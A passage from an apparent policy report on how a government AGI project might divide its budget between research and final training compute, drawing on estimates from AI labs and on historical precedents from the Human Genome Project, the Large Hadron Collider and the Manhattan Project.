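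Economists have estimated something close to γ, the number of times efficiency doubles when cumulative research input doubles. Tadepalli collects several estimates. The last column applies the split rule to each:

| What the estimate covers | γ | Range | Best research share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computer chess | 0.83 | 0.53 to 1.12 | 45% |
| Language models, mainly running costs (Tadepalli's own) | 1.07 | 0.45 to 2.52 | 52% |
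| Computer vision | 1.2 | 0.4 to 3.6 | 55% |
| Computer vision, a separate estimate | 1.26 | 0.73 to 2.09 | 56% |
| Language models | 1.89 | 1.07 to 3.21 | 65% |

Tadepalli estimates γ by dividing the growth in efficiency by the growth in laboratory staff, which has been about 2.4× a year. Chips used for experiments are also a research input, and OpenAI's computing power has grown about 4× a year, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). If research effort were half staff and half chips, it would have grown about 3× a year. γ would then be about 0.8, and the best share of the budget to spend on research would be about 45 per cent.

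### What the rule leaves out

A new project adds its research to everything that others have already done. If it can use outside research that would cost S dollars to repeat, efficiency rises with (S + R)^γ, and the best research spending becomes

R = (γ × B − S) ÷ (1 + γ)

With a budget of $100 billion and γ = 1, the project should spend $50 billion on research if it starts from nothing, $30 billion if it can use outside work worth $40 billion, and nothing if that work is worth $100 billion. A project that absorbed the leading American companies and their methods could therefore put most of its money into chips.

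A research team ten times larger will not finish ten months of work in one month, because some researchers will duplicate each other's work and others will have to wait for results. A project with a two-year deadline should therefore assume a lower γ than the one in the table. The rule also assumes that each doubling of research spending brings the same proportional gain, but ideas may run out, and some gains appear only in very large runs.

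The most serious omission is that research also needs chips. A project that owns its cluster can use the same machines for experiments and for the final run. A 100-day run takes up only 9 per cent of three years, so much of the choice between compute and research is about how to use machine time. But a government that buys all its chips in the last year, when they are cheapest, will have none for experiments before then.

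The rule extends to several research inputs. Cunningham and colleagues show that when a laboratory minimises its costs, each input's share of research spending equals the percentage by which research effort rises when that input rises by 1 per cent. If γ = 1 and these shares are one-third for staff and two-thirds for experiments, the best budget is 50 per cent for the final run, 33 per cent for experiments and 17 per cent for staff.

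### Can researchers replace chips?

Those shares stay fixed only if staff and chips can replace each other to a moderate degree. The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures this. When wages rise 1 per cent relative to the price of chips, a laboratory that minimises its costs increases its chips per researcher by σ per cent. Chips can replace staff fairly easily if σ is well above 1, but the laboratory needs the two in nearly fixed proportions if σ is near zero.

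Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, estimated σ from data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. They had 27 observations, each covering one company in one year, and fitted

ln(research compute ÷ staff) = σ × ln(wage ÷ price of compute) + constant

The estimated elasticity of substitution was σ = 2.58, which suggested that staff and compute were good substitutes. Compute had become much cheaper relative to wages, and the companies had bought far more of it per employee.

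They then tried a version in which the research input is the number of experiments a laboratory can run at close to the size of its largest model. As models grow, each such experiment needs more chips, so its price has risen faster than wages. When they added the logarithm of training compute to the equation to account for this, they estimated σ = −0.10. A negative value is impossible in their model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and a value of zero would mean that extra researchers achieve nothing without extra experiments.

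Whitfill and Wu point out that if the simpler version were right, adding training compute should not have changed σ. The change favours the second version, but their data on research compute are weak. They had one reported ratio, for OpenAI in 2024, and assumed that every company's research compute was a third of its training compute in every year. This assumption makes the number of large experiments constant. It also means that training compute, the variable they added to the second equation, is partly used to calculate the quantity that equation is meant to explain. Cunningham and colleagues, who include Whitfill and Wu, call the findings inconclusive.

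The research budget depends on whether tests must grow with the planned run. Suppose a project plans a $10 billion run and needs 50 tests at a hundredth of that size, which cost $5 billion in total. If the planned run grows to $100 billion and the tests have to grow with it, they cost $50 billion, and hiring more people does not lower that cost. If good researchers can learn the same things from tests at a thousandth of the size of the run, the tests still cost $5 billion.

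Peter Barnett's *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (2025) suggests that many algorithmic ideas do not need large experiments. Barnett estimated the compute used to develop 36 pre-training innovations in Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, and found that a team limited to eight H100 chips could have developed about half of them. But among the innovations that took substantial resources, the compute needed doubled every year. The count also treats minor adjustments and major advances as equal, so planners cannot use it to determine how much of the total gain small budgets would still produce.

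### How laboratories divide their money

Leading companies put only a small share of their research computing into final runs. Epoch AI broke down OpenAI's 2024 spending using reports of figures the company had shown investors. OpenAI spent about $5 billion on computing for research and development (R&D) and $1.8 billion on serving its models. Of the R&D computing, around $500 million went on the final runs behind released models, including GPT-4.5. The rest went on experiments, synthetic data, basic research and models that OpenAI never released.

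The cost estimate for GPT-4.5 is rough. Epoch AI assumed 40,000 to 100,000 H100 chips, 90 to 165 days and $1.50 to $3 per chip-hour. Multiplying the highest values gives about $1.2 billion, which would still be less than a quarter of the R&D total.

Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, made similar estimates for two Chinese followers, MiniMax and Z.ai, from the companies' Hong Kong IPO filings.

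| Company | R&D computing | Share spent on final runs | γ that would justify the share |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% | 9.4 |
| Z.ai, mid-2024 to mid-2025 | $216 million | 12.3% | 7.1 |
| MiniMax, late 2024 to late 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% | 3.4 |

The last column applies the split rule to computing alone, and counting staff as research would raise the values further. OpenAI's and Z.ai's values are far above the published estimates of γ. Three explanations are more likely than companies spending too little on final runs. Their experiments also benefit later models, which a single national project would not have. R&D computing includes some work that a planner might count as part of the run, such as producing its training data. Finally, a company can use only a limited number of chips at once for a final run, and only for a limited number of months before a competitor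 releases something better.

A government planning a single large run should therefore probably devote more than a tenth of its computing to that run. But if it treats the reported cost of a final run as the cost of developing a model, it will underestimate the computing bill by a factor of four to ten.

Spending totals for 2026 are public, but how companies divide the money is not. Epoch AI reports that OpenAI planned to spend $50 billion on computing in 2026, three times as much as in 2025. Anthropic's disclosure that most of its 2026 models took less than 10²⁶ FLOP to train gives a rough idea of its split. At $2 per chip-hour, with chips running at a quarter of their peak speed, a 10²⁶ FLOP run costs about $225 million. Reinforcement learning uses chips less efficiently, and at a tenth of peak speed the cost is about $560 million. Anthropic spent $9.9 billion on computing and infrastructure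 in the third quarter alone. Much of that went to serving customers, but a single final run was still a small part of the total.

Two proposed national budgets spend far more on computing than on staff. The institute that Juijn and colleagues proposed in 2024 would spend about 14 per cent of its budget on staff and 78 per cent on chips, buildings and connections. Leicht's project would spend 13 per cent on staff and a little under 60 per cent on computing. Research could take a much larger share than staff do, because the itemised costs do not separate chips for experiments from chips for final runs. If Juijn and colleagues' institute divided its computing between the two as OpenAI did in 2024, research would take more than four-fifths of its budget.

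### Are AI agents replacing staff?

Laboratories can now also buy research labour in the form of computing, by running AI agents. In mid-August 2026 the median OpenAI researcher used more than $600 worth of agents a day at list prices, according to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026). By October the figure was $2,400, according to a second OpenAI study, published in November and reported in The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026). At the October rate, 250 working days of use comes to $600,000 a year, more than the roughly $350,000 that a junior researcher there earns. OpenAI's own cost is presumably below the list price.

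The agents are doing some of what staff used to do. When researchers gave them tasks that would take a person two to four hours, they completed 46 per cent, up from 23 per cent in March. For tasks that would take four to eight hours, the rate rose from 13 to 35 per cent. Researchers had also changed which tasks they handed over, so better delegation may explain part of the rise.

In OpenAI's survey of 101 people, the median respondent would give up 40 per cent of their team for three months of access to the best agents. If six people with agents are worth ten without them, agents raise each person's output to about 1.7× what it was. The question was hypothetical and covered a short period, but this estimate is within the range of 1.4× to 2× that Cunningham and colleagues cite from a METR survey of technical workers.

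Agents are much weaker at deciding what to try. Interviewees criticised agents' research judgement, and high-level planning made up a tiny fraction of their output in OpenAI's September figures. Agents also do some technical work badly. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, reports a 75 per cent failure rate on complex code for running models.

More labour also increases the demand for experiments. The number of experiments per active experimenter at OpenAI reached a record in August, partly because the company had more chips, and OpenAI expects computing to matter more as other bottlenecks ease. Its researchers readily find uses for chips. When new security rules that month cut the chips allocated to reinforcement learning on its Astra models by 59 per cent in a week, researchers shifted work to other models, which offset about 85 per cent of the drop.

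In a national budget, AI agents mainly shift spending from salaries to computing. If agents multiply every researcher's output by the same factor, k rises in the split rule but the best research share stays the same. That share should rise only if agents also increase γ, which measures how strongly research responds to extra money. If large experiments are the bottleneck, agents will raise γ less than their success on individual tasks suggests.

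### Using other people's research

A project's discoveries spread to rivals. This does not matter if the government wants to reach a fixed capability, but if it wants a lead, methods that rivals copy immediately add nothing to that lead. If a fraction m of the project's efficiency gain, measured in logarithms, leaks to rivals, the best research share for a government seeking a lead is γ(1 − m) ÷ (1 + γ(1 − m)). With γ = 1, this share falls from a half to a third if half the gain leaks, and to zero if all of it does, because only the chips would then give the project an advantage.

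Secrecy protects a project's lead but slows its learning. Outside researchers cannot find its mistakes or build on its methods, and scientists who want to publish may refuse to join. If the project also restricts what its teams may tell each other, it loses some of the benefit of being large.

The opposite plan, buying chips and relying on published methods, may leave too little expertise to apply those methods well. In *Absorptive Capacity* (1990), Wesley Cohen and Daniel Levinthal argued that a firm's ability to recognise, understand and apply outside knowledge depends on what it already knows, which comes largely from its own research. Companies therefore do research partly so they can learn from others, and useful outside knowledge can be a reason to do more of it.

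Chinese AI companies offer a rough test of whether followers can save on research by copying the leaders. If they could, they would need few experiments and could spend most of their computing on final training runs. Denain and Wu find that MiniMax spends a larger share on final runs than OpenAI does, but Z.ai's share is close to OpenAI's, and MiniMax's would also fall to about 12 per cent without its video models. Data from three companies, with wide margins of error, can't settle the question, but even the company with the highest share puts more than three-quarters of its R&D computing into other work. Epoch AI adds that copying takes time, because a follower has to work out which ideas matter and then train a new model for perhaps three months while the leader keeps working.

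A state with chips but no experienced researchers would be worse off, because it could not tell which published methods were worth copying.

### Three portfolios

The table compares three ways to spend $100 billion, with 10, 50 or 90 per cent going to research. Each figure gives the effective compute as a share of what the best possible split would achieve under the same assumptions. In the last two rows, γ = 1 and the project has access to outside research worth $100 billion. In the final row, it can use all of that outside research only if it spends at least $20 billion on its own research, and the share it can use falls proportionally below that amount.

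| Assumption | Mostly chips (10% research) | Balanced (50%) | Mostly research (90%) | Best research share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| γ = 0.5 | 74% | 92% | 25% | 33% |
| γ = 1 | 36% | 100% | 36% | 50% |
| γ = 2 | 6% | 84% | 55% | 67% |
| Outside research free to use | 99% | 75% | 19% | 0% |
| Outside research usable only with own research | 56% | 78% | 20% | 20% |

The balanced portfolio never achieves less than three-quarters of the best result, while each of the other portfolios does very badly under some assumptions. It is the sensible default for a government that does not know γ, provided the research budget includes the chips for experiments.

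Spending mostly on chips is a good choice for a project that already has the methods and the people, such as a merger of the leading American companies. It is much riskier for a country that starts with neither, even though chips are the easiest part to buy and announce.

The portfolio that spends mostly on research into new methods looks poor in every row of the table, but the table measures only effective compute for one run. This portfolio makes more sense for a government that cannot afford a competitive run and hopes to find a method that the leading companies have neglected, or one that makes AI more trustworthy. The government still needs enough compute to test its ideas at a convincing scale, and it has to decide in advance who will pay for a large run if one of them works.

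A government can improve on the default once the project is running. Cunningham and colleagues suggest asking research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the computing, or both. A more expensive version would give teams randomly chosen amounts of each and compare their results. If doubling the staff alone achieved almost nothing, the government would know the project was short of chips for experiments and could move money to computing before hiring anyone else.

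## How did earlier government science projects plan around falling technology costs?

The Human Genome Project is the best-documented example of a large government project whose cost depended on fast-improving technology. Between 1990 and 2003, this international programme worked out the order of the roughly three billion bases (the chemical letters of DNA) in the human genome. Its planners put off most of the work until better methods arrived, but in 1998 a private company set out to finish before them, and the project became a race.

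### Waiting by design

In 1988 the National Research Council published *Mapping and Sequencing the Human Genome*, in which a committee of biologists considered whether the United States should map and sequence the genome. The report estimated that in 1987 a skilled worker in a good laboratory could sequence, or read, 50,000 to 100,000 bases a year. Each worker cost about $100,000 a year with supplies and overheads, so a base cost $1 to $2. Even at the faster rate, sequencing the human genome would have taken 30,000 person-years and $3 billion.

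The committee recommended paying for better technology while laboratories practised on stretches of about a million bases, several times longer than anyone had yet sequenced. Large-scale sequencing would wait until it was cheaper. The committee rejected both starting at once in one or a few large centres and making no special effort. Mapping, which means locating known markers along the chromosomes, could start immediately, because a map would help scientists find disease genes long before the sequence was ready.

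The recommended budget was $200 million a year for 15 years, or $3 billion. That would only just have covered the human sequence at the lowest 1987 price, and the project also had to pay for maps, databases and the genomes of other species. The plan therefore depended on falling costs. The committee divided the project into three five-year periods and assumed that, for the same money, laboratories could take on work five times as complex in each period as in the one before, a gain of about 1.38× a year. The committee wanted laboratories to be able to sequence a billion bases a year by 2000.

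The rule for finishing a long calculation soonest gives a rough check on this plan. If all 1,200 people the committee expected to employ had sequenced at the faster 1987 rate, the work would have taken 25 years. With productivity rising 1.38× a year, they would have finished earliest by waiting about six and a half years, until the whole job would take about three years. The best starting date would therefore have been around 1994 or 1995.

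### What happened to the price

The US agencies in charge, the National Institutes of Health (NIH) and the Department of Energy (DOE), kept to this approach. Their plan for the first five years, *Understanding Our Genetic Inheritance* (1990), aimed for methods that could sequence DNA at $0.50 a base. They planned to complete only 10 million bases of human DNA in that time, a third of one per cent of the genome.

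Three years later, Francis Collins, who led the NIH programme, and David Galas, who had led the DOE's, reported in *A New Five-Year Plan for the U.S. Human Genome Project* that the price target might be met by 1996 but that laboratories were still far too slow. They set a new goal of a capacity of 50 million bases a year by 1998, a rate at which sequencing the human genome would have taken 60 years. They wanted $100 million a year for sequencing technology alone. In 1993 the whole US project received $171 million, while its planners had projected a need for $219 million.

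So the agencies were waiting for better technology while spending less than planned on developing it. The price fell slowly at first:

| Date | Price per base | What the figure is |
|---|---|---|
| 1987 | $1 to $2 | The 1988 committee's estimate |
| Mid-1990s | About $0.75 | Cost according to the head of a leading British centre |
| 1998 | About $0.50 | The usual figure for genome centres, though the best were cheaper |
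| November 2002 | Under $0.09 | Official figure for finished sequence |

The price of sequencing fell about 1.1× a year from 1987 to 1998, then about 1.5× a year from 1998 to 2002, which was faster than the committee had assumed. The 1987 estimate was probably too low because it assumed a pace that nobody had kept up for long, so the early fall may have been somewhat steeper than the table shows. Even so, most of the saving came after laboratories began sequencing on a large scale. Large-scale sequencing lowered the price, and the lower price made it easier to justify more sequencing.

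The planners predicted the size of the price drop quite well but not its timing. The committee's assumptions included two fivefold gains, which would cut a starting price of $1 to $2 a base to between $0.04 and $0.08. The U.S. Department of Energy's *Research Goals* lists a price under $0.09 by late 2002, along with a capacity of more than 1.4 billion bases a year.

### The argument over when to start

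In September 1994 Robert Waterston, who ran the sequencing centre at Washington University in St Louis, worked out a plan for sequencing the whole genome with John Sulston's Sanger Centre, near Cambridge in England. Theirs were the two most productive sequencing laboratories in the world, and each produced at most 10 million bases a year. Waterston proposed that each should expand to 200 million a year for about $20 million, or roughly $0.10 a base. With a third partner, they could cover the genome in five years from 1996.

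The low price depended on first producing a draft that was 99.9 per cent accurate, then bringing it up to the official standard of 99.99 per cent more slowly. Sulston's memoir of the project, *The Common Thread* (2002), describes the dispute that followed.

Sulston argued for starting because the existing method already worked. Laboratories separated DNA fragments by size in a gel and read off the bases, and they were getting better at it every year. He also argued that starting at once would lower total spending on medical research, because without a shared sequence other researchers would spend a great deal on separate searches for individual genes.

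Eric Lander, who ran a genome centre at the Whitehead Institute, thought the plan was premature because the two laboratories had not automated enough. He wanted to spend a couple of years building a system that could expand twentyfold. An NIH review panel objected to spending heavily on the current approach when a better one might appear within three years. Mike Dexter, who chaired the British review and later became director of the Wellcome Trust, the medical charity that funded the Sanger Centre, later defended the review's caution. He said many people had wondered "what's the rush?" and that buying old machines and expensive chemicals would have been partly a waste of money.

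Sulston answered that the project could have started without buying everything at 1995 prices. It would have spent the first years on mapping and gradual expansion, and reached full production only in 1998. By then, the centre's experienced staff could have adopted any better technology, instead of "coming to it cold". His funding request already assumed a steep fall in cost. He asked for £147 million over seven years to finish a third of the genome, or about £0.15 a base, when the going price was about £0.50.

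The funders compromised. The Wellcome Trust gave Sulston about £60 million to sequence a sixth of the genome, and Britain's Medical Research Council added £10 million, some of it for other work. The NIH gave Waterston a quarter of what he had requested for the first year. In April 1996 it started pilot projects at six centres, with about $20 million for the first year. The projects were to sequence 3 per cent of the genome in two years, and the NIH would choose a strategy for the rest in 1998.

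Opinion was already moving towards Sulston and Waterston's position. *The End of the Beginning*, an editorial in *Genome Research* (Boguski, Chakravarti and Gibbs, 1996), noted a shift over the previous year towards the view that current methods were good enough to start sequencing, since no revolutionary technology was in sight and the greater danger was a delay in getting the sequence.

Sulston thinks events proved the funders wrong. The gel-based method improved without any breakthrough technology, and costs fell fivefold in five years while output at the main centres rose twentyfold. This is good evidence against waiting for a breakthrough, since the savings came largely from doing the work, but weaker evidence that the 1996 pilots were a mistake. Collins still defends the pilots as the way to bring in new centres and learn to produce high-quality sequence, and Sulston accepts that Lander's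 automated production lines later proved worthwhile.

### The race with Celera

In May 1998 the biologist Craig Venter announced a company, later named Celera Genomics, that would sequence the human genome in three years. The instrument maker Perkin-Elmer put up at least $300 million. It also owned ABI, which made the sequencing machines that almost every genome laboratory used. Celera was to get 230 of ABI's new model, which was several times faster than the old one and needed less human handling.

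Venter planned to save time by skipping the public project's mapping step, which broke the genome into large pieces and worked out where each one belonged before sequencing them piece by piece. Celera would instead break up the whole genome at once and rely on computers to fit the fragments together. That is hard with human DNA because about half of it is repeated stretches that look alike. Maynard Olson, a geneticist at the University of Washington, told Congress that the result would have about 100,000 serious gaps. Sulston writes that this prediction was accurate.

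Newspapers reported that Celera would sequence the human genome for about a tenth of the public project's $3 billion. The comparison was misleading because Celera's price was for a draft of one genome, while the public budget covered a finished sequence, several other species, technology research and studies of ethics. Finishing alone made up at least half the cost of sequencing. Still, halfway through its 15 years, the public project had finished only 3 per cent of the human genome, or 13 per cent including unfinished pieces, and its leaders feared that Congress would stop funding it.

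Within a week of the announcement, the Wellcome Trust responded by doubling the Sanger Centre's funding so that it could sequence a third of the genome, although Sulston had prepared the funding request months earlier. In September Collins announced plans for a draft in 2001 and a finished sequence in 2003, two years ahead of the original date. In February 1999 he proposed moving the draft up to the spring of 2000.

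*Contemplating the End of the Beginning* (2001) describes the reasoning behind the plan to produce a draft of the human genome. The five largest centres might together produce 36 million reads a year, each about 500 bases long, of which about three-quarters would be usable. That comes to 13.5 billion bases, which would cover the genome four and a half times. Four to five times was enough for a draft. But some centres would have to raise output tenfold within months, and past attempts to do more than double or triple it in a year had almost always failed.

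The Human Genome Project's new sequencing machines worked badly for the first few months, and by September 1999 its centres were well behind schedule. By January 2000 the centres were reading 1,000 bases a second around the clock. The project and its private competitor, Celera, announced their drafts of the genome together in June 2000.

The scientists disagree about how much of the acceleration Celera caused. Waterston attributed it to better machines and Celera's announcement, according to The Scientist's *Stepping Up Mouse Sequencing*. Collins accepts that the competition was an extra incentive but thinks the big advances in output would have happened anyway, since most grew out of the project's earlier work.

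Both can be right, because they explain different things. The machines would have arrived without Celera. But the public project's 1998 plan, to produce a quick draft and finish it later, was close to the one Waterston had proposed in 1994, when the funders had no competitor and declined to pay for it in full. Celera probably had more effect on the funders' willingness to spend than on the technology.

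The push for speed also strained cooperation. Lander wanted centres to sequence pieces at random so they would not have to wait for maps. Sulston feared that this would ruin the agreed division of labour and drive out the smaller German, French and Japanese groups. He told Collins in an angry email that the change could destroy the international project. They settled the matter by having Waterston's laboratory supply mapped pieces to the other American centres.

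### Who paid for the fall in cost

Most of the fall in sequencing costs came from the project and its suppliers. NIH and DOE money helped to develop the method behind the fast new machines, according to *The Human Genome Project*, a 2003 review by Collins, Morgan and Patrinos, who headed the three main funding programmes. The centres' purchases encouraged ABI to build the machines. Project scientists also wrote software that assembled fragments more accurately and found ways to automate sample preparation. Progress outside the project, especially in ordinary computing, helped too, but few other customers needed to read billions of bases.

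The Human Genome Project finished in April 2003, more than two years early and for less than planned. Forbes' *How Human Genome Sequencing Went From $1 Billion A Pop To Under $1,000* (2022) gives the total as about $2.7 billion. Eric Green, director of the US genome institute, estimates that the first human genome itself accounted for about $1 billion of that.

Sequencing a human genome now costs less than $1,000, a millionfold fall in less than two decades, or roughly 2× a year. The price therefore fell faster after the first genome than before it, partly because today's machines read short fragments and match them against the existing sequence, which the first project could not do. Frontier and catch-up progress in AI differ in the same way. A government that wanted a human genome only for its own sake could have saved almost all the money by waiting until 2020, if someone else had paid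 for the first one.

### Flat budgets at the Large Hadron Collider

Experiments at the Large Hadron Collider, the particle accelerator at CERN near Geneva, store and analyse their data at computing centres in about 40 countries. Funding agencies have generally held these centres to flat yearly budgets. The centres replace their oldest machines each year, so their capacity grows only as fast as hardware gets cheaper.

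Planners for the Large Hadron Collider long assumed that the same money would buy roughly 20 per cent more computing each year. By the late 2010s the gains had slowed, and the experiments began to publish projections for both 10 and 20 per cent annual growth. Over ten years, capacity grows 2.6-fold at the slower rate and 6.2-fold at the faster one. Early projections for an upgrade of the collider, due to start around 2030, showed it needing several times more computing than a flat budget would buy.

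The physicists could not influence server prices, because they buy a tiny share of the world's servers and the fall in cost came from outside demand. Instead, they rewrote programs to run faster, moved some work to graphics chips and stored each particle collision in a more compact form. In effect, they made up for slower hardware progress with algorithmic progress of their own. Nobody had to delay the accelerator, but staff spent years on programming that they would otherwise have spent on physics.

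An AGI budget that relies on a steady fall in chip prices runs the same risk, and a shortfall would be harder to make up. Collider physicists know how much data the machine will produce, so they can calculate years ahead how large the shortfall will be and how much the software must improve.

### Paying for every route at once

The Manhattan Project had no falling price to wait for. In 1942 nobody had produced enriched uranium or plutonium in the quantities a bomb needed, and American scientists had five possible methods. Three would separate the rare, explosive form of uranium from the common one by spinning uranium gas in centrifuges, forcing the gas through porous barriers, or bending beams of uranium in magnetic fields. The other two would make plutonium in reactors.

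James Conant, one of the officials in charge, argued that the five methods of making material for an atomic bomb looked about equally promising, but that some would probably take six months or a year longer than others. If the government dropped any of them too early, it might unknowingly keep a slow one. He thought pursuing all five might cost $500 million. The army soon abandoned centrifuges, but it built full-scale plants for gas diffusion, magnetic separation and plutonium, and later added a fourth process that separated uranium by heat. It started building the gas-diffusion plant before anyone had made a working version of the porous barrier the process needed.

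The whole project cost about $2 billion, roughly four times Conant's figure, including about $1.4 billion for the three main plants. The duplication saved time. None of the uranium processes was ready to do the whole job alone by 1945, so engineers fed the output of one into the next to make the material for the Hiroshima bomb. The Nagasaki bomb used plutonium. The first test took place less than three years after the army took charge.

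The Manhattan Project's own research and construction produced all the improvement in its technology, since there was no outside market. Within weeks of the end of the war, the army shut down most of the magnetic separation plant because gas diffusion was much cheaper. If the government had not been racing an enemy, it could have built only the gas diffusion plant, some years later, for a fraction of the money.

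American leaders also rushed the Manhattan Project because they feared a German bomb, but Germany had decided in 1942 not to attempt a full-scale programme. Allied investigators found convincing evidence of this only in late 1944, when most of the money had already been committed.

### Where the comparison with AGI breaks down

The genome planners could measure their goal because they knew how many bases there were and had set a standard of no more than one error in 10,000. Managers could report every week how much was left, and two other centres rechecked sample files from each centre. A planner could therefore multiply the price per base by three billion to get a budget. Even so, people confused a draft with a finished sequence, which made Celera look far cheaper than it was. The equivalent number for AGI is F, the compute the target would need with today's methods, and nobody knows it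 to within several orders of magnitude.

The Manhattan Project faced similar uncertainty about how much material a bomb would take, though the range was far narrower than the spread of Cotra's anchors for AI. In late 1941 a committee of the US National Academy of Sciences estimated that a bomb would need between 2 and 100 kilograms of explosive uranium. When General Leslie Groves took charge in autumn 1942 and had to plan the plants to produce the material, the scientists still trusted their estimate only to within a factor of ten.

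The genome project also had little to lose by helping others. Its centres had agreed to publish new sequence within 24 hours, and Celera could download all of it. Celera also bought machines that the public project had helped develop, so both benefited from the same fall in costs. Public leaders worried that a company would control access to the genome, which gave them a reason to finish quickly, but they had no reason to fear another country also knowing the sequence. An AGI project that publishes a better training method, or pays a chipmaker to improve its products, may lower its rival's costs.

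The genome sequence also would not lose much value by arriving late. Collins and colleagues describe its useful life as perpetual, whereas the Hubble Space Telescope was expected to last 15 to 20 years. Delay mattered more for individual genes, because the first to file could win a patent. A Utah company applied for a patent on a breast-cancer gene the day before a British team published its discovery of the same gene. For the sequence as a whole, the decay rate δ in the waiting rule was close to zero, which made a long wait much easier to justify than it would be for AI used in cyber-defence.

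The Manhattan Project's research lowered an adversary's costs. Soviet spies obtained the design of the Nagasaki bomb, and the Soviet Union copied it for its first test in August 1949. Soviet engineers still had to build their own reactors and factories, but they already knew that a bomb was possible and which design worked.
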